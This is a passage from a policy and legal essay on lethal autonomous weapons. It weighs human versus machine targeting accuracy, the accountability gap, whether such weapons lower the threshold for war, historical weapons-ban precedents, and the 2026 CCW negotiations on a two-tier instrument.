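Schmitt's two cases support his conclusion that a "man in the loop is not a panacea", but they do not show that a machine would have done better. The Vincennes's computers had the correct altitude, but a climbing aircraft is not necessarily an airliner, and a clearer display might have prevented the disaster just as well as an autonomous ship. In the Black Hawk case, there was no machine judgment to compare with the pilots', and the target was military. Schmitt also chose both cases because people had failed. A fair comparison would include the times when people rightly held fire and the errors machines make in similar conditions. In 2013, he accepted that nobody could yet either conclude or rule out that autonomous weapons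 would be less harmful.

Twelve years later, Heller had much better evidence about people than about machines. For people, he relied on psychological research into bias, stress and lack of sleep, and on figures for how often soldiers miss or misidentify their targets. Bo objected that there are no clear benchmarks for human targeting decisions. Schwarz and Renic traced two of Heller's figures for machines to company publicity. One was Malong Technologies' claim of 94.78% accuracy in recognising objects. The other, "nearly 95% certainty" in identifying weapons, came from a promotional video for a scanner meant for shopping malls and hotels. Neither figure is much evidence of how a machine would perform on a battlefield, and Heller agrees in his reply that corporate claims need "a large grain of salt".

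Neither Heller's reply nor Schwarz and Renic's critique cites a field comparison of autonomous and human-controlled attacks on similar targets, which would need many attacks of both kinds. In April 2025 Human Rights Watch (2025) wrote that humans still made the final decisions on specific attacks, although it also cited a UN report that loitering munitions had "hunted down and remotely engaged" fighters in Libya. Heller says autonomous weapons are already replacing soldiers in Ukraine, but the newspaper report he quotes describes a small drone that flew itself towards a man after locking onto him. Software had replaced the pilot, but under the Pentagon's definition the drone would be autonomous only if it had also selected the man as its target.

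Heller would permit an autonomous weapon in a given combat situation only if the state that wants to use it shows that it can comply with IHL at least as well as human soldiers would there. His argument does not depend on machines meeting this standard today. He thinks they may meet it in the near future in the air and at sea, but not for decades in dense cities, and perhaps never. He accepts that some situations need human judgment, such as an encounter with two boys playing with toy guns. His standard is stricter than requiring only that a weapon have some lawful use. Its weakness is that the state would normally be judging its own evidence.

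That evidence would come largely from tests, and Bo doubts that accuracy on a sample of data shows how a system will behave in new circumstances. Heller answers that armies cannot train soldiers for every circumstance either. Machines can practise without sleep, and their training does not have to recreate the fear of death to be realistic. This is a fair point, but a fault in a program, unlike an individual soldier's mistake, is present in every copy. If testing misses it, the error can recur wherever the weapon is in use until engineers correct it.

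Bo's strongest objection is that comparing humans with machines is artificial, because armies mostly combine the two. By June 2026 the adoption of military AI was "a global phenomenon", according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), and much of this AI helps people choose targets. Schwarz and Renic describe operators of Project Maven, an American targeting system, approving as many as 80 targets in an hour. Bo fears that at this speed people will simply trust the machine. Heller replies that such trust does harm only when the machine is wrong, and that the danger when it is right is that people will ignore it.

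More accurate software can still lead to more mistaken attacks if it increases the total number of attacks. Suppose a headquarters approves 10 attacks a day and gets 1 in 10 wrong. With new software, it approves 80 a day and gets 1 in 20 wrong. The error rate has halved, but mistaken attacks have risen from one a day to four. Greater accuracy therefore does not guarantee that the software saves lives overall, though it could if the extra attacks shortened the war.

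### Who is liable when nobody foresaw the killing?

Human Rights Watch (2012) warned that it would be hard to hold a commander, programmer or manufacturer legally responsible for a robot's actions. Schmitt thought this warning rested on a false premise, because people still decide how to program the machine and where to send it. A programmer who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is accountable for them. An operator commits the crime of indiscriminate attack by sending a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants into a place where both are present. Commanders are liable if they order such an attack, or if they know or should know of it and neither stop it nor act against those responsible.

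Anderson and Waxman agreed that individuals could be held responsible for grossly improper design or deployment. They thought computer code might make people's value judgments easier to examine, since it records them. But they thought it was a mistake to focus on trials. In their view, the law of war protects people mainly by binding each side as a whole, through its planning, rules of engagement and weapons reviews. They would not give up a real reduction in harm just to ensure there is always someone to blame.

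Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) accepts that courts could convict someone who deliberately misused an autonomous weapon. It raises concerns about killings that nobody intended or could foresee.

An invented case shows how the accounts differ. An army sends an autonomous drone to destroy armoured vehicles on a country road. The drone has passed its legal review and realistic tests, the commander has checked for civilian traffic, and the mission will last an hour. A bus appears with metal irrigation pipes on its roof, which make it look like an armoured vehicle to the drone's radar. No test had revealed this problem, and the drone kills twelve passengers.

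On Schmitt's account, probably nobody has committed a crime. The programmer did not set the drone to attack buses, the operator had good reason to think it could tell buses from military vehicles, and the commander had no warning. The attack was not necessarily disproportionate either, because proportionality depends only on expected harm. In Schmitt's example, someone who expects five civilian deaths and causes fifteen has not broken the proportionality rule if five would have been acceptable.

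Anderson and Waxman would look to the state for accountability. But the responsibility they describe applies mostly before an attack, and the state's planning and review were sound here. Their discussion of accountability does not identify a claim that the passengers' families could bring.

Human Rights Watch would also find no individual liable, and calls this the accountability gap. Command responsibility does not close this gap, because it makes commanders answer for crimes by their subordinates, and a machine cannot form the intent that a crime requires. A civil suit would probably fail as well. An American army would be immune from claims over its choice of weapons, its combat activities in wartime and its acts abroad. The manufacturer would be immune if it had followed the government's specifications and had not deliberately misled the military.

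In a pure accident like this one, nobody would have committed a crime even if a human pilot had made the same reasonable mistake about the bus. But if the mistake were unreasonable, as when a soldier saw the passengers clearly and fired anyway, the soldier could go on trial. If a machine had equally clear images and fired, there might be nobody to try, since the people who built and deployed it might have taken every reasonable care.

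The size of the gap depends on how predictable the weapons are. Once the army knows about the pipes, a commander who sends the same drone down the same road has a much weaker excuse. But this works only if the army can find out what went wrong. *A Hazard to Human Rights* warns that nobody can currently trace how deep-learning systems reach their decisions, so an investigation might not help anyone predict the next failure. The US Senate committee's draft would require records of how weapons select targets, which would help but might not solve this problem.

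Legislators could make compensation available by waiving immunity or by paying victims without proof of fault. Human Rights Watch replies that compensation is not accountability, because victims are also entitled to see the guilty punished. In the bus case nobody is guilty, so punishing someone would be unfair. The choice is therefore whether to allow weapons that will sometimes kill unlawfully with nobody to blame. Anderson and Waxman would allow them if they reduced harm overall. That condition is still unproven, and the prospect of punishment is one of the things that makes people careful. Heller's 2025 reply does not address the issue, although Bo had put "inevitable accountability gaps" in her title.

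### Would leaders go to war more readily?

Human Rights Watch warned in 2012 that replacing troops with machines could make it easier to go to war, which would shift the burden of conflict onto civilians. Greater precision could also make it easier to go to war, since a war that seems likely to kill few civilians may meet less opposition.

Anderson and Waxman considered it "morally and practically misconceived" to withhold autonomous weapons for fear that leaders would fight too often. They argued that if such a weapon would protect soldiers or civilians, withholding it for this reason treats those people as hostages, "mere means to pressure political leaders". They noted that critics had raised the same objection to drones and high-altitude bombing. They also thought that some uses of force are desirable, for instance to stop atrocities, and that safer weapons might make these possible.

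The hostage reply is strong when a war is already under way and the weapon would spare civilians in it. It is weaker when the weapon protects only the attacker's soldiers. Schmitt is right that IHL does not require attackers to accept risk, but IHL governs how people fight wars, and the objection is about whether they start them. The reply also leaves out the people who would die in additional wars. If machines halved the civilian deaths in each war but made wars three times as common, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

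Both sides also change their moral standards here. Anderson and Waxman answer the dignity argument by saying that performance is what matters, but they answer this one by saying that nobody may use people as mere means. Human Rights Watch would reject even an error-free weapon because of how it kills, yet it objects to safer wars because of their results. A person can care about both principles and results, but then neither side can dismiss the other's argument just because it appeals to one or the other.

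Anderson and Waxman also argue that the number of wars depends far more on politics, law and diplomacy than on any weapon. This is plausible, but weapons could still make some difference. Anderson and Waxman mention drones and high-altitude bombing to show that the objection is old, but they don't ask whether leaders who had them used force more often, which would be an obvious test.

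## Could a ban work, and what have states chosen by 2026?

A treaty banning every autonomous weapon would probably fail to bind the states most likely to use them, and the main advocates of a ban now want something narrower. Governments have not agreed on the narrower version either. On 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave themselves two years to draft an instrument and left open whether it would be legally binding.

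### Definitions, holdouts and inspections

Anderson and Waxman's practical case against a ban starts from the observation that weapons become autonomous in small steps. Suppose an army buys a drone that needs a person to approve every shot. A software update lets the drone recommend targets, a later one lets it fire unless the operator objects within ten seconds, and another cuts the ten seconds to two. States could reasonably disagree about which update created an autonomous weapon.

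The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepted in 2016 that autonomy was increasing incrementally, but still wanted limits. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021) explains that experience with existing weapons can show where to set those limits. This is a fair reply, since lawmakers often set limits on things that vary gradually, such as driving speed. But each state will want the limits set so that its own weapons stay legal.

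Anderson and Waxman also expected the states whose conduct matters most to stay outside a ban. Human Rights Watch (2016) replied in *Making the Case* that a ban stigmatizes a weapon, which can influence even governments that never sign. It also thought a complete ban would be easier to enforce than rules about where and when to use the weapons, because a government that owns them may break such rules in an emergency.

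Holdouts are a problem for regulation too. In 2026 the United States, Russia and Israel opposed legally binding rules of any kind, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. Non-binding standards may attract more signatures, but a government that would cheat on a treaty can ignore them even more easily.

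The technology also has civilian uses. Software that recognises a truck for a delivery company can recognise one for an armed drone. Human Rights Watch answered that a ban on development need only cover work that is intended for fully autonomous weapons or has no other use. That would protect ordinary firms, but inspectors still wouldn't know what to look for. South Korea's sentry robot presumably looks the same whether or not it is set to refer decisions to its operators. Investigators might find it easier to tell after an attack, if the weapon kept records and the government handed them over. Anderson and Waxman's programme has the same problem, made worse because most test results would be shared only with allies.

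### Submarines, gas, landmines and lasers

Opponents of a ban cite the history of the submarine. Britain proposed abolishing submarines at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, but other navies refused. States later agreed that a submarine should normally put a merchant ship's crew and passengers in a place of safety before sinking it. The submarine had to surface to do this, and so lost its main protection. Germany and the United States accepted the rule, but both sank merchant ships without warning in the Second World War. States evidently abandon rules that make a useful weapon almost useless. But the rule they abandoned was a regulation, so the example counts against regulating autonomous weapons as much as against banning them.

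The history of poison gas is more mixed. In 1899 a group of states promised not to use projectiles designed to spread it, but armies used gas on a vast scale in the First World War. The 1925 Geneva Protocol again prohibited its use. Italy and Japan still used gas in Ethiopia and China, but the main powers in Europe did not use it against each other's troops in the Second World War, probably as much from fear of retaliation as from respect for the law. In 1993 states agreed to ban making and stockpiling chemical weapons, and to let inspectors visit civilian chemical plants. States can therefore police a weapon whose ingredients have ordinary uses, though software is harder to police because an army can copy or change it in minutes.

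Campaigners prefer the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines as a precedent. Consensus talks in the CCW had produced only weaker rules, so sympathetic governments negotiated the ban elsewhere. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the United States restricted its own use of mines for years, which supports Human Rights Watch's point about stigma. The treaty's influence has limits, though. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave it because they feared Russia.

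The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the best precedent for a preemptive ban, since states agreed to it before the weapons were in general use. Schmitt replied that states gave up little by accepting this ban. A laser designed to blind people permanently has one narrow use, and armies kept the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs. Autonomy could improve almost any weapon, so a general ban would require states to give up much more. But the protocol shows that a treaty can forbid one use of a technology and allow the others. A ban limited to certain autonomous weapons would resemble the protocol more closely than the ban Schmitt criticised.

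### Was a ban premature, and is it now too late?

In 2013 opponents also called a ban premature because the weapons it targeted did not exist. This was only partly true, since Israel's Harpy could already hunt radars without supervision. But no army had publicly fielded a machine that it could send into a town to pick out fighters among civilians. In February 2024, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* still described lethal autonomous weapons as "not yet in widespread development".

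The fact that such machines did not yet exist was a good reason to withhold judgment on how well they would perform, but a weaker reason to delay a treaty. Human Rights Watch argued in *Making the Case* that when the possible harm is serious, states should act before the science is certain. Anderson and Waxman's own case for early legal review supports acting early, because a government that has spent too much on a weapon to admit its faults will also be reluctant to give it up in treaty negotiations.

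Autonomous weapons were in use by 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) gave Ukraine as an example. In November the Reuters report in The News International referred to their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) also said countries were already using weapons that can select and attack targets without a human.

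It is much less clear how often this happens. Neither the campaign's paper nor the Reuters report identifies an attack in which a machine chose a person to kill. In the Newsweek article *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, Edwards (2026) cautions that the AI-assisted targeting used in Ukraine and the Middle East is not necessarily fully autonomous.

Deployment makes it easier for campaigners to demonstrate the threat but harder to obtain a ban, which would no longer be preemptive and would have to take weapons away from armies that are fighting with them. Supporters of regulation can no longer say that there is nothing to measure. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, which Edwards quotes, the United States argued that state practice already shows that "appropriate use of autonomous functions" can reduce the risks to civilians. That phrase covers far more than autonomous weapons.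 A missile that steers itself to a target chosen by a person has autonomous functions, but its record is little evidence of what happens when a machine chooses the target.

### From a general ban to two tiers

The campaigners' demands have changed since 2013. Stop Killer Robots now wants a treaty that regulates autonomous weapons through rules on "meaningful human control" and prohibits systems that target people. According to Edwards, Human Rights Watch called in 2025 for a two-tier treaty, which would ban weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control and regulate the rest.

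How much Human Rights Watch has conceded depends on how the new treaty would define "meaningful" control. Its 2012 definition of a fully autonomous weapon already included machines whose supervisors had too little scope to intervene. A strict definition of meaningful control could therefore prohibit most of what the old ban would have covered, but Harpy might be allowed if a commander could meet the test by choosing the area, the time limit and the kind of target.

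The ICRC wants to prohibit weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict, and weapons that target people. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) set out how to include both prohibitions in the text states were negotiating that August. The draft already prohibited using a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires, and the ICRC asked states to keep that paragraph. It also proposed a new paragraph prohibiting systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or given a target profile that represents people. The wording about presence, proximity or contact closely follows the landmine treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine.

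The prohibition on unpredictable weapons would barely change the law. The ICRC describes the draft paragraph as putting an existing rule into practice, and Schmitt also thinks that using a weapon whose effects an attacker cannot control is illegal. A treaty could still make the rule clearer and easier to apply.

The prohibition on targeting people would be new. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons that target people would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians, or on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them. The rule's drawback is clearest in Wood's example of the enemy headquarters, where the treaty would forbid the drone that shoots the soldiers inside even if the lawful alternative was a bomb that killed more civilians. Anyone who expects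 such cases to be common should oppose the prohibition, but if they are likely to be rare, there is good reason to support it.

For the remaining weapons, the ICRC would allow attacks only on things that are military "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. Their status is less likely to change than that of a civilian bus, which can become a lawful target while it carries troops but may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon arrives. Earlier drafts had included this restriction, but negotiators removed it.

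Much of the dispute is therefore now about whether states need new binding law and whether that law should protect people from being targeted, rather than about whether to ban autonomous weapons as a class.

### What states agreed in September 2026

In 2023 the CCW's parties asked a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them, to draft by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

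Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, described the result at a preparatory meeting the following week, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements, which are not binding, define the weapons and affirm that IHL applies to them, with related prohibitions. They also require control and human judgment, list measures to reduce risk during a weapon's life, and cover responsibility and accountability. France said at the same meeting that the report confirmed an approach divided between prohibitions and regulations.

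The definition was an advance because Anderson and Waxman had doubted states could agree on one. Paragraph 25 covers any combination of a weapon and the technology it works with that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system", resulting in loss of life.

According to a United Nations transcript of the 4 September session, the chair interpreted the definition as depending on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon apparently falls outside the definition if people have picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, but inside it if they specify only a category and let the weapon find examples. A short attack on a known tank column would therefore probably not count, while a Harpy searching for any enemy radar probably would, since its strikes can kill the crew. The Pentagon draws a similar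 line. The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

The wording leaves other boundaries uncertain. The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) required a "functionally integrated" combination of parts, but the final text drops those words. The legal scholar Aurel Sari argued in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the omission matters for networks, where one sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere confirm it and any of several weapons fire. Read literally, the definition could include sensors merely because they could contribute to an attack. States might then have to conduct Article 36 reviews of equipment that is not itself a weapon.

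Consensus also required concessions, and Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. France listed subjects that still needed work, including legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. These are serious omissions for weapons that receive software updates or learn in use, because a review of the original version may be of little use in assessing the current one. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

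Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations. Türkiye said the references to control and human judgment set no standard beyond existing IHL, and that the work should not become the basis of a binding instrument. Leaving the text's purpose unsettled helped states reach consensus.

### The November conference

That question went to the CCW's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding treaty and wanted states to negotiate it within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting.

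The United States proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument. In a working paper described by Edwards, it argued that states could adopt and update non-binding rules faster, and that a treaty would create a separate legal regime for the countries that ratified it. Both points have some force, but speed is an odd argument for a plan that would add five years to more than a decade of talks. The proposal otherwise resembles Anderson and Waxman's programme. In September the US delegation had also asked for voluntary exchanges about national practice and for subgroups on technical and legal questions.

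Russia went further in resisting new rules. According to the United Nations transcript, it told the September preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions or prohibitions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. It also claimed the weapons had major humanitarian advantages. India wanted more deliberation and warned against stigmatising the technology, while China asked for a mandate everyone could accept.

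European governments took different positions. Austria wanted a negotiating mandate and a protocol. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was willing to combine it with political commitments. France could accept negotiations but promised to work towards a mandate that everyone would support. Britain and Italy praised the September text and the CCW but did not commit to a treaty at that meeting.

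Because the CCW works by consensus, any of its 128 parties could block a decision. The News International reported that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings. The talks ran until after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November, and the parties agreed to spend two years on "the elaboration of an international instrument". Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, told AFP that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and accepted "elaborate" instead, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He expected the parties to work out which weapons IHL forbids and which ones states can regulate.

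The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward, in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down", and Human Rights Watch called it disappointing. The result is closer to the American position on legal form, since nothing commits states to a treaty, and closer to the campaigners' position on timing. The parties now have to draft something, which goes beyond another round of discussion, but any state that dislikes the draft can still block it.

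### How many states want a treaty?

Reports of support vary widely because they count different things. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the total halfway through the November conference, while the campaign's figure of 130 covers every country that has expressed support to date. Higher totals generally come from votes on UN General Assembly resolutions, which are less demanding. The 2025 resolution called on CCW parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025), so a state could vote for it without promising to support a treaty.

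| States | What the figure counts |
|---|---|
| More than 70 | Ready to negotiate from the expert group's text, including 66 CCW parties |
| 98 | Supported a binding instrument by the middle of the November 2026 conference |
| 130 | Have expressed support for a binding instrument, in any forum |
| 156 | Voted for the 2025 resolution in a General Assembly committee |
| 163 | Apparently also a count of votes for a resolution, not of support for a treaty |

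These figures show that a large majority of governments disagree with the American and Russian view that existing law is enough, but they don't measure support for banning all autonomous weapons.

That majority has a way to start negotiations without consensus. Stop Killer Robots explains that under Article 8 of the CCW, states can propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN must convene a conference if a majority of the parties agree. That takes 65 states, and 66 parties had said by August that they were ready to negotiate. But some may have meant negotiations that included the major military powers. South Africa, for example, wanted a negotiating mandate in 2026 but warned against moving the talks outside the convention, because the convention's strength is that it brings those powers together with everyone else.
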